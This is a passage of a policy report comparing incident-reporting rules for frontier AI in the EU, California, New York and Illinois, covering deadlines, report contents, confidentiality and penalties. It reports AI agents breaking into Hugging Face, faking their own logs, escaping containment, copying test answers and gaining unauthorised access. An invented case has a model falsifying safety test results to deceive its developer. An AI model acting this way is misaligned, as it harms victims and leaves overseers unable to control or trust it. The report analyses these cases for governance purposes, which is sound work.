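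The wiki incident could meet part of SB 53's definition of a reportable event. An agent that copies test answers misleads its developer about what it can do, and one that passes on tips for escaping containment undermines the developer's controls. Both could count as deceiving OpenAI. The main obstacle is the law's catastrophic risk condition, because agents posting on a wiki they were only allowed to read is very different from agents causing mass casualties. OpenAI could argue that the agents were disobedient but not very dangerous. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover this incident.

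### Three invented cases

The 2026 incidents all involved agents that went beyond their instructions and caused little physical harm. Three invented cases test other parts of the definitions.

**Stolen weights.** A data center employee copies the weights of a frontier model. Police arrest him two days later, and there is no sign that anyone has used the copy. In the EU, the Commission would expect a report despite the quick arrest, but its view that such a breach is a serious incident is open to challenge. SB 53 does not require a report. If someone used a second copy to hurt people a year later, the theft would become reportable under SB 53, long after a warning could have helped.

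**A death linked to a chatbot.** A woman with chest pain asks a chatbot whether she needs an ambulance. It tells her that she probably has heartburn, and she dies that night. Her son finds the conversation and sends it to the developer. This is a serious incident in the EU if the advice led to her death, and a signatory of the EU Code of Practice should report the death once it suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood". The developer doesn't need to be certain that she had meant to call for help before the chatbot reassured her, or that treatment would have saved her.

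SB 53 would not require a report of the same death. Nobody stole the model's weights, the chatbot was not out of control in any ordinary sense, and it did not deceive its developer. Even 60 deaths from the same bad advice would probably not be reportable, because the law doesn't list wrong medical advice among the causes of catastrophic risk.

**Deception without harm.** A developer uses a frontier model to run safety tests on its successor. The model deletes results showing that the successor can help design a biological weapon, replaces them with harmless ones and tells the engineers that the successor has passed. An engineer discovers the switch a week later, before the successor's release. SB 53's deception category is meant for cases like this. The model misled its developer to defeat a safety check, and nobody had designed the work to elicit deception. The hidden results also concerned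 a biological weapon, which makes the increase in catastrophic risk much easier to show than in the wiki case.

In the EU, none of the four harms has occurred, so the event is a near miss at most and requires no incident report.

The table sets out all six cases, assuming that the developer has signed the EU Code of Practice and is large enough for both laws to apply. The Hiroshima Code's column shows what a company should record or share. The Seoul commitments have no column because they don't mention incident reporting.

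| Event | EU law | SB 53 | Hiroshima Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | Probably reportable as a cybersecurity breach, if a model involved was on the EU market | Probably not reportable: no injury, and the increase in catastrophic risk is debatable | Share as a security risk and a dangerous capability |
| Anthropic models' access to three organizations | Probably reportable on the same condition | Probably not reportable: no known injury or deception of Anthropic | Share as a security risk and a dangerous capability |
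| Agents on the German wiki | Probably not reportable: none of the four harms, and hardly a serious breach | Probably not reportable: possible deception, but little sign of catastrophic risk | Record the incident; share the agents' methods as a safety risk |
| Stolen weights, no injury | Disputed: reportable on the Commission's view, not if a breach must cause one of the four harms | Not reportable unless death or injury follows | Share as a security risk |
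| One user's death linked to a chatbot | Reportable if a causal link is reasonably likely | Not reportable: fits none of the four categories | Record the incident; share any wider safety risk it reveals |
| Deception of the developer, no harm | Not reportable: a near miss | Reportable | Share as a dangerous capability |

Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that, in practice, companies still choose how, when and what to report after an AI breakout.

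### Whether either legal definition contains the other

Each definition covers incidents that the other does not. The chatbot death is a serious incident in the EU but not a critical safety incident in California, and the falsified test results are reportable in California but not in the EU. A company that applied only one definition worldwide would eventually miss a report that the other law required.

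Apart from California's deception category, almost everything SB 53 covers also falls under the EU definition. If a model helps someone build a chemical weapon that kills 60 people, the deaths are both a catastrophe under SB 53 and a serious incident under EU law. But California also counts minor injuries. If an agent that controls a warehouse robot ignores repeated commands to stop, and the robot bruises a worker's arm, SB 53 covers the event as a loss of control that causes bodily injury. The EU definition does not cover it, because a bruise is not serious harm to health.

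Large financial losses are another possible exception. If an agent acting on its own stole $1.2 billion from a bank, the theft would exceed California's threshold. Whether it would be a serious incident in the EU depends on whether stolen money counts as harm to property, which the Commission has not made clear.

SB 53 covers very little of what the EU definition covers. It does not cover discrimination by a hiring tool, however many applicants the tool affects. Nor does it cover the permanent loss of one hospital's records, unless the incident also meets another of California's tests. The EU will probably receive many more reports than California, because a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users will sometimes give fatal advice, while few developers will ever have to report a catastrophe.

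Lawmakers could narrow the gap by adding deception to the EU definition, but the testing exemption would still limit what the definition covers. A developer is most likely to catch a model deceiving it during development, when the AI Act may not yet apply to the model. SB 53 avoids this problem because it also covers unreleased models.

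## Who receives a report, how soon and with what content

EU rules give a developer between two and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm, while California allows 15 days for most critical safety incidents. California will often receive reports much later than the EU, because its 15 days usually can't start until the developer discovers that someone has been hurt. An EU report must also contain far more, and the developer has to keep updating it.

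### Who receives the report

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, as act legal quotes it, requires a developer to report a serious incident involving a systemic-risk model to the AI Office "and, as appropriate, to national competent authorities". The EU Code of Practice uses nearly the same phrase. Neither text explains when a national authority should also get a report. If criminals use a model to attack a Belgian hospital, for example, the Belgian government will want to know, but a developer in San Francisco may struggle to work out which authority to notify. Its best option is probably to report to the AI Office on time and ask who else needs a report.

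In California, developers usually report incidents to Cal OES. In an emergency, section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. The section doesn't clearly excuse the developer from reporting to Cal OES, so a company that has called the police should still file the ordinary report.

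The federal government is still designing its own reporting channel. In October 2026 the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Hoefer (2026) reports in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the task force then put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of creating a process for these disclosures.

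Companies already report some events to the federal government without one. Anthropic asked a model to fill out a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications over two periods of testing. Anthropic itself told the government, according to Hoefer. Nobody was hurt, and there is no sign that the model was deceiving Anthropic, so SB 53 almost certainly didn't require a report.

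The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments do not set a fixed recipient for incident reports, so a company has to choose who receives each one.

### Reports from outside the company

The public learned of the 2026 break-ins through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government testers. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research organization GovAI, treats this as a sign of important gaps in the official systems. One way to fill them is to let people outside the developer report incidents.

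In California, any member of the public can report a critical safety incident through the same portal as developers, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains. The agency must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's. Singer and colleagues count the sorting of incident information among the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. If Cal OES reads the public's reports only when it has time, it could miss incidents that companies would rather not report.

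Outsiders will also find the form hard to complete, because it requires an explanation of why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. When Hugging Face discovered the intrusion in July 2026, it knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not whose agent it was. It could not have known whether the agent had also deceived its developer, which was the only way the incident might have qualified.

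In the EU, signatories promise to tell outsiders how to report incidents, both to the company itself and through any direct channel to the authorities. A business that has built a product on someone else's model could therefore go to the AI Office without first persuading the model's developer that there is a problem. A business that provides a high-risk AI system may also have its own duty to report under Article 73.

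Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026) that such reports from elsewhere in the supply chain are essential for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run where the developer can't see them. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself from one device to the next. If someone released such a worm, the owners of the infected computers would probably notice before the model's developer did.

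Matias and Zhang wrote about New York's law, but their argument applies equally to California's. A right to report is of limited use if the person who notices the problem has never heard of the portal. They recommend making reporting cheaper and easier, which would probably help outsiders more than large developers with legal departments.

### Deadlines in the EU and California

The AI Act's only deadline for reports on systemic-risk models is "without undue delay". Samwald and colleagues turned this into specific numbers of days for companies that sign the EU Code of Practice.

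| Rules | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |
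| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |

A death has a later deadline than a data breach, probably for two reasons. An attack on a power grid or a theft of weights may still be going on, so an early warning can limit the damage, and the link between a model and a death often takes longer to establish. But an early warning can also matter after a death. If a chatbot has given one user fatal medical advice, it may give the same advice to another user the next day, so ten days is a long time to wait.

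The EU deadlines are outer limits. Signatories also promise to report without undue delay, so a company that has all the facts on the first day shouldn't wait until the fifteenth. Signatories may miss a deadline only "in exceptional circumstances", which the safety chapter doesn't define. The deadlines probably count weekends, because Samwald and colleagues wrote "business days" elsewhere in the chapter when they meant to exclude weekends. Small and medium-sized companies may be exempt from some of the reporting commitments.

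A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, has only the Act's general wording to follow. It could argue that three weeks was a reasonable time to investigate a death. The AI Office would probably compare that with the ten days signatories get, so the company would need a good explanation.

After the first report, the two systems differ much more. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, then submit a final report within 60 days. An incident counts as resolved once the company has taken steps to repair the harm, where possible, and to assess and reduce the related systemic risks. A theft of model weights can therefore count as resolved even if the company never recovers the stolen copy.

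If several similar incidents happen in quick succession, a signatory may cover them in the reports on the first one, as long as it meets that incident's deadlines. This should help when one faulty update causes the same harm to many people, because the AI Office learns more from one report on the fault than from many nearly identical ones.

Under SB 53, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one but doesn't have to. If a company reports that a model injured two people and later finds that it injured 20, the reporting section doesn't require it to correct the number.

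### What starts each clock

In the EU, the reporting period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. Suppose a cyberattack shuts down a port on January 4 and is in the news the next day. If the developer finds out on January 25 that the attackers used its model, the period starts on January 25. This is fair to the developer, which can't report a connection it doesn't know about, but the AI Office may wait weeks to learn of the model's role.

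The wording is less clear when a company only suspects that its model was involved. Signatories must report if they suspect a causal link "with reasonable likelihood", but one could argue that a company with only a suspicion is not yet "aware" of its model's involvement. The better reading is that the reporting period starts once the company suspects a reasonably likely link. Otherwise signatories would have to report suspicions but would have no deadline for doing so.

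California's 15-day period starts when the developer discovers the critical safety incident. Stolen weights or loss of control meet that definition only if they cause an injury, so the period doesn't start until the developer knows about the event, the injury and the connection between them. A company that learns about a theft in March and an injury in June has 15 days from June at the earliest. The period can start without an injury only if a model has deceived its developer, or if a catastrophe has destroyed property without hurting anyone.

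The harm requirement also weakens the 24-hour rule, which covers only dangers that come from a critical safety incident. If thieves are about to use stolen weights against a hospital but no one has been hurt yet, there is no critical safety incident, so on a literal reading the developer has no duty to warn anyone within 24 hours. The legislature is very unlikely to have intended this. A sensible developer would call the police anyway, but the rule mostly helps when someone has already been injured and more injuries may follow.

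### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws with shorter deadlines. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on July 6, 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the Illinois act closely follows the definitions and thresholds of the other two laws.

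| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Cal OES | DIGIT, an office in the Department of Financial Services | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Attorney General |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Urgent deadline | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, for most provisions |

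DIGIT stands for the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* (2026) describes the 72-hour duty as applying to large frontier developers, but the text in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) applies it to every frontier developer. The public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT, which, like Cal OES, doesn't have to review these reports.

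New York also has a better rule for when the reporting period starts. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that a critical safety incident has occurred, or when it learns enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. Without the second condition, a company with strong evidence of an incident could delay its report by putting off its own conclusion.

New York's shorter deadline of 72 hours should be manageable, because the law requires the same small amount of information as California's. But the first report may be wrong, and New York, like California, allows the developer to amend it without requiring it to. The deadline would work better if developers had a duty to correct mistakes.

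Large developers will also have to register with DIGIT. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, each must pay a share of the state's cost of administering the law and name three contacts, so officials who receive a worrying report will know whom to call. DIGIT has already opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*. The law covers only models that are developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but that should include almost any widely used model.

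The Illinois deadlines and recipients come from a summary by the Illinois Senate Democrats. The duty's start date is slightly less certain. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog, reports that most provisions take effect on January 1, 2027, and the rules on safety frameworks and independent audits follow later. On this account, incident reporting probably begins in January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same date for the law but says many of the substantive duties begin in 2028, so a developer would need to check whether incident reporting is one of them.

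*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three state laws by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The three states largely agree on which events to report but not on where to send the reports or how quickly, so from 2027 a developer could have to report the same incident to four state offices.

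### What a report must contain

Under Measure 9.2 of the EU Code of Practice, a complete report covers nine items:

1. when the incident started and ended, at least approximately;
2. the harm, and the victim or group affected;
3. the chain of events that led to the incident;
4. the model involved;
5. the available evidence of the model's involvement;
6. what the company has done or plans to do in response;
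7. what, if anything, the company recommends that the authorities do;
8. a root cause analysis, including the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed;
9. any connected patterns in the company's monitoring data, such as earlier near misses.

The first report needs only the first seven items. This division is sensible because a company can usually describe what happened within days but may need months to find out why. Companies report to the best of their knowledge and note what is missing. More severe incidents require more detail. Companies may redact what other EU laws forbid them to disclose.

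The seventh item may be the most useful in an emergency. If a developer knows that thieves are using its model against hospitals, it can suggest that the AI Office warn other hospitals and tell them what to look for. Officials may not know enough about the model to think of this themselves.

One weakness of the root cause analysis is that the company investigates itself. GovAI notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation, and recommends one for sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Even an honest company may get the cause wrong. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding certain results, can give models an incentive to mislead investigators. The agents that attacked Hugging Face faked parts of their own activity logs, so OpenAI's root cause analysis might have been badly wrong if it had relied on those logs alone.

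GovAI therefore also wants rules on which data developers must preserve. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice must keep incident documentation for at least five years, but the safety chapter does not list the raw logs an outside investigator would need. SB 53's section on incident reports has no retention rule.

The European Commission published a template for reporting the nine items on November 4, 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes it as a way to demonstrate compliance with Article 55(1)(c), so it could also be useful to a company that hasn't signed the EU Code of Practice. The Commission hoped the template would make reports more consistent, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* (2025). Act legal noticed that it has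 no field for whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The omission is odd in a system built around successive versions, but it is a small flaw because a company can write the stage at the top of the report.

California requires only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model. New York requires the same four. A developer could provide them all in a paragraph without explaining the cause or what it was doing to prevent a repeat.

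A good argument for a short first report is that paperwork shouldn't distract engineers who are trying to contain an incident. But SB 53 never requires the longer report that should follow. Its reporting section also doesn't expressly give Cal OES the power to demand more information, so the agency may have to rely on the company to volunteer it.

None of the EU's nine items directly matches the question about internal use. Adding it would be useful, because a model's use inside the company can help determine whether the AI Act applies to the model before release. The Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments do not specify what an incident report must contain.

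### An example: stolen weights and a hospital

Suppose a large California developer has signed the EU Code of Practice and sells a frontier model in Europe and across the United States. On March 3, 2027, its security team discovers that an intruder has copied the model's weights. No one appears to have used them yet.

On March 15, attackers use the stolen model to break into a hospital in Belgium. They destroy its patient records and their backups, and the hospital has to postpone operations. The next day, investigators show the developer strong evidence that the attackers used its model. No one has reported an injury yet. On March 22, the hospital announces that a patient has died because the attack delayed her surgery. The developer finishes its corrective measures on June 14.

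The table shows each report due, assuming that Illinois's reporting duty is in force and that its clock works like New York's.

| Due in 2027 | Recipient | Subject | What started the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 8 | AI Office | Theft of the weights | Discovery of the theft on March 3 |
| March 18 | AI Office | Disruption of the hospital | Evidence of the model's involvement on March 16 |
| March 23 | Police or another suitable authority | Imminent danger to other people, if there is any | News of the death on March 22 |
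| March 25 | DIGIT in New York | Theft that resulted in a death | News of the death on March 22 |
| March 25 | Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Theft that resulted in a death | News of the death on March 22 |
| April 1 | AI Office | The death | News of the death on March 22 |
| April 5, May 3 and May 31 | AI Office | Updates | First report, filed on March 8 |
| April 6 | Cal OES | Theft that resulted in a death | News of the death on March 22 |
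| August 13 | AI Office | Final report | Resolution on June 14 |

The developer may also have to send a Belgian authority the reports it files with the AI Office. The state reports are due even though the patient died in Belgium, because the definition of a critical safety incident does not require the injury to happen in the United States.

The March 8 report is the easiest for a developer to dispute, because it is unclear whether a theft without any of the four harms counts as a serious incident. If it doesn't, the first EU report is due on March 18, after the hospital has lost its records, and the monthly updates run from that date.

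Filing on March 8, a week before the attack, would not take long. The developer could give the approximate date of the break-in, explain how the intruder got in, name the model, list the access logs it has kept, and describe how it has secured its systems. It would state that it knows of no harm so far. It might also recommend that the AI Office alert hospitals and other likely targets.

After the attack on the hospital, the developer should file a new first report by March 18 and can then cover everything in a single series of updates. Saving the attack for the theft update due on April 5 would be risky. The two-day deadline exists for disruptions like this one, and the rule on combining reports is meant for similar incidents, whereas a theft and the destruction of a hospital's records are very different. The developer should also file a new first report for the death, although if it already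 knows of the death, it could include it in an earlier update.

Whether anyone has to call the police by March 23 depends on what the thieves are likely to do next. They still have the weights and have shown they are willing to attack a hospital. If there are signs of another attack, the 24-hour rule clearly applies. If there are none, the developer could argue that the danger is real but not imminent, though relying on that argument would be foolish.

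The Cal OES deadline could also be later if the developer claims that it didn't discover a critical safety incident until a medical examiner confirmed the cause of death on April 28. Its report would then be due on May 13, 71 days after it found out about the theft. The hospital's announcement should be enough to start the reporting period on March 22, but SB 53 has no "reasonable belief" rule like New York's to settle this. Even if the period does start on March 22, Cal OES might not receive a report until April 6, almost a month after the AI Office could have received its first warning.

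## Confidentiality, publication and the consequences of reporting

California and the EU both keep incident reports out of public view, so the public learns little from them. A company still takes a legal risk by filing one, because neither jurisdiction promises that the authorities won't use the report against it.

Calling a report "confidential" can mean that only certain officials can read it, that they can't pass it on, that the public can't obtain it, or that nobody can use it against the company that filed it. A company may get one of these protections without the others. For example, a report that the public can't obtain may still be used as evidence in court.

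| | California | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who in government may read a report | Cal OES and the Attorney General | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Whether they may pass it on | Yes, to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies | Yes, to other authorities that apply the AI Act |
| Whether the public can obtain it | No right to the report; an anonymized annual summary from 2027 | No routine publication; the Commission can refuse many requests |
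| Whether it can count against the company | No rule prevents this | Reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it brings no immunity |

### Who in government may read a report

SB 53's need-to-know rule probably doesn't protect incident reports, because it is in the subsection on quarterly summaries. But the rule covers "any reports related to internal use of frontier models", according to the text Counsel Stack reproduces, so a developer could argue that it includes a report on an incident during internal use.

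Either Cal OES or the Attorney General may pass on an incident report or an employee's whistleblower report. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. This duty is weak, because an official can consider a risk and send the report anyway. The section doesn't require officials to tell the developer, and it sets no confidentiality rules for the recipient. A copy held by a federal agency would come under the federal Freedom of Information Act, which has its own exemption for trade secrets.

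In the EU, Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. It protects trade secrets and source code in particular, as well as investigations and public security. The EU Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) confirms that the AI Office will treat signatories' information under this article. A company that hasn't signed, such as Meta, should get the same protection, because the Act itself provides it.

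Article 78 still allows authorities to exchange information and issue warnings. If the AI Office learned that thieves were using a stolen model against hospitals, it could warn other hospitals without publishing the developer's report. Governments outside the EU can receive confidential information only under separate conditions.

Article 78 protects the confidentiality of what the AI Office receives, so companies have less reason to leave information out of their reports. Signatories may redact a report only as far as other EU law requires. For instance, a developer might have to remove a patient's name under data protection law, but it couldn't redact the description of a failed safeguard just to keep it from competitors.

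### What the public can see

SB 53 exempts developers' incident reports, the quarterly summaries and employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, which otherwise lets anyone request state records. A journalist therefore has no right to a report even after the danger has passed. The developer can still publish its own account.

From January 1, 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. SB 53 doesn't exempt the annual report from the Public Records Act, so the public should be able to get it.

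Anonymity will be hard with so few companies. LawAI could name only two frontier developers in January 2026, so if Cal OES described a single case of deception in any detail, informed readers could probably guess the company. The agency might respond by publishing little more than a count of incidents. The count for 2026 could be zero. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, but Cal OES concluded that the break-in did not meet the reporting threshold.

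The EU Code of Practice doesn't provide for an annual summary of incidents, and its safety chapter includes no commitment to publish incident reports. Signatories publish shortened versions of their safety frameworks and model reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may remove sensitive commercial information. People in the EU can request documents from the Commission under a general access law, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure.

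The Commission sometimes reveals whether a report exists. It confirmed that OpenAI had reported the takeover of the German wiki and had filed no formal report on RubyGems. Outsiders can use this to check whether a company is reporting at all, but not to learn why an incident happened or whether the company fixed the cause.

There are good reasons to keep a new report secret, since it may describe a security hole that attackers could still use or contain a victim's personal data. These reasons weaken with time. Once a developer has closed the hole, the authorities could publish most of the root cause analysis without helping attackers, and other developers could learn from it. Neither California nor the EU Code of Practice provides for such later publication.

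### Whether a report can count against the company

In the EU Code of Practice, signatories recognize that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The Commission repeats this in its reporting template. Act legal compares this principle to the EU's rules on data breaches, under which a company that reports a breach doesn't automatically face a sanction.

If a developer reports that a user died after a chatbot told her not to call an ambulance, the principle means only that the AI Office shouldn't treat the report as an admission that the chatbot caused her death or that the developer broke the law. An honest root cause analysis could still give the AI Office grounds to investigate, because a complete report includes any safeguards that failed, and Article 55 also requires the developer to reduce systemic risks. The principle also doesn't bind American courts.

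SB 53's reporting section has no such statement, and the required contents of a report make one more necessary. A developer must explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. If a model escaped its control and someone died as a result, the developer has to say so in the report, which would be very useful to a lawyer for the victim's family.

The Public Records Act exemption wouldn't necessarily keep that sentence out of a lawsuit, because it limits only what the public can demand from the state. The family's lawyers could ask a court to order the developer to hand over its own copy. Wei and Heim list this among the questions lawmakers should settle in advance. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents.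 The survey measured intentions, and AI companies may respond differently from physicians, but their lawyers would probably also worry about discovery.

### Secrecy under the voluntary frameworks

In the Hiroshima Code and the Seoul commitments, the exceptions for intellectual property, commercial secrets and security are mainly reasons to withhold information. EU law instead requires a company to give the AI Office sensitive information, which the Office must protect.

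The voluntary frameworks also offer no protection to a company that shares information about an incident. If it publishes an account on its blog, regulators and lawyers can read it. If it sends the account privately to a government, any protection comes from that government's laws. A cautious company would therefore describe the incident in general terms or say nothing, and either is compatible with both frameworks.

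The security exception in the Seoul commitments justifies withholding dangerous details from the public, but not from a government agency that can keep them secret. The Hiroshima Code's intellectual property exception also covers information shared with public authorities, which seems unnecessary where the law already requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential.

### Penalties for failing to report

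The maximum penalty is far higher in the EU than in California. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to €15 million or 3% of its annual worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The percentage sets the limit when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million.

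These are upper limits, and the fine for a first failure to report would probably be much lower. The Commission has to consider how serious the violation was, how long it lasted, and any commitments the company made under a code of practice. It can also fine a company for giving incomplete or misleading answers to a formal request for information, so concealing an incident from investigators could lead to a second fine.

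Section 22757.15 of California's Business and Professions Code sets a civil penalty, only for large frontier developers, of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. Frontier developers with revenue below $500 million must also report critical safety incidents, but this section sets no penalty for those that fail to report.

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. If its model has caused someone's death, a lawsuit could cost it much more, so a company that cared only about money might prefer to hide the incident and risk the fine. The chance that an employee will tell the authorities is probably a stronger incentive to report than the fine.

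The voluntary frameworks impose no fines, but a company can still face legal action over what it says about its safety practices. In its November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, California alleges that the company misled the public by promising safeguards and secure testing it didn't provide. If a court accepts that argument, a safety framework a company published under the Seoul commitments could also be used as evidence against that company. This would make the promises more meaningful, but it might also lead companies to promise less.

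### The investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic

The break-ins of summer 2026 were the first real test of how authorities treat a company that discloses an incident. OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts in July. Within five months, OpenAI faced two lawsuits, and both companies faced possible formal investigations in the EU.

| Date in 2026 | Action |
|---|---|
| Early August | Fifteen state attorneys general tell OpenAI to preserve its records |
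| September | California's Attorney General announces an investigation |
| September 29 | A public interest law group sues OpenAI |
| October 1 | California's Attorney General reveals a subpoena to OpenAI |
| October | EU requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic become public |
| November 16 | California sues OpenAI |
| December 4 | Bloomberg reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies |

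#### The American cases

The states' letter told OpenAI to preserve everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026). Forkast reports that this included safety policies, testing procedures and records on unreleased models, and that the states warned of sanctions if OpenAI failed to keep them. The letter did not demand that OpenAI hand over the records, but a company normally gets such a warning when someone is considering a lawsuit.

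The law group argues in its lawsuit that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control before the attack on Hugging Face (Law360, *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*). The group holds OpenAI responsible for what its agents do (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

California's own lawsuit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Lecher (2026) reports in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* that Attorney General Rob Bonta is asking the court for civil penalties and an order that OpenAI change its practices. The cover page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General’s Office also cites the state's public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The omission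 fits with Cal OES's view that the break-in wasn't reportable, so a company can follow the reporting rules and still face a lawsuit over the same event.

Some of the most damaging facts in the complaint came from OpenAI. The company had said it realized it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later. The state treats this as proof of "alarming gaps" in OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI also admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and the state cites this to argue that the known attacks may be only a small part of the problem.

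Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and "redacted copies of a few dozen external communications", and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has ruled on these allegations. According to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that it was working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces. If that is true, other companies presumably have similar incidents that the public hasn't heard about.

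#### The European cases

OpenAI and Anthropic both gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The first requests covered security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring of how people use them. Constantin reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described these requests as going to providers of the most advanced models around the world. A company that had disclosed nothing could also have received one, so it is harder to see the requests as a punishment for voluntary disclosure.

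The possible formal investigations are more clearly about the break-ins. They could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies. It wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected organizations in the EU.

Bloomberg's sources said the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would be a separate violation from failing to report. A company could report an incident fully and on time and still face a fine for the careless test it described, unless the Act's exemption for research and testing protects it.

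#### Whether the investigations discourage candor

A lawyer at another AI company could reasonably conclude from these cases that it is safer to say less. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered information and received more questions. California used OpenAI's own statements in its lawsuit. Wei and Heim also cite research suggesting that companies that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, which would leave investigators with less evidence even after a serious accident.

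However, OpenAI had little choice about disclosing the Hugging Face attack. The victim had already announced it, and investigators might have traced it to OpenAI, so staying silent risked a worse scandal later. The public didn't learn of the German wiki takeover until Reuters linked it to OpenAI, months after it happened. When an incident has an outside victim, investigations probably encourage early disclosure, because a company that waits may have to explain both the incident and the delay.

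After the first investigations began, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all publicized further cases of agents acting without authorization, according to Mission Local. This is only weak evidence that investigations don't deter disclosure, because outsiders don't know how many incidents the companies kept to themselves.

The investigations have already produced information that the reporting rules did not. SB 53 doesn't require developers to report most losses of control in which nobody is hurt, so without Bonta's inquiry California might never have learned of the more than 80 cases. OpenAI's voluntary openness was also limited. It let outside researchers study its agents' behavior only from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well its safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident, terms that an attorney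 general with a subpoena doesn't have to accept.

On balance, the investigations were justified. Their main drawback will be that they discourage developers from disclosing incidents nobody else knows about. California alleges, for example, that OpenAI's agents once gained administrator access to critical systems inside the company. If another developer discovered something similar, with no outside victim and no clear duty to report it, the events of 2026 would give it a strong reason to keep quiet. But regulators would benefit from hearing about such a case, because agents in a later incident might reach systems outside the company.

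### Lessons from nine other industries

Wei and Heim looked at how other American industries deal with this problem. They studied reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare, and compared them on seven design choices:

- whether the goal is learning or accountability;
- who submits reports and who receives them;
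- whether the system covers safety, security or rights;
- whether it collects only harmful events or also near misses and hazards;
- whether reporting is mandatory;
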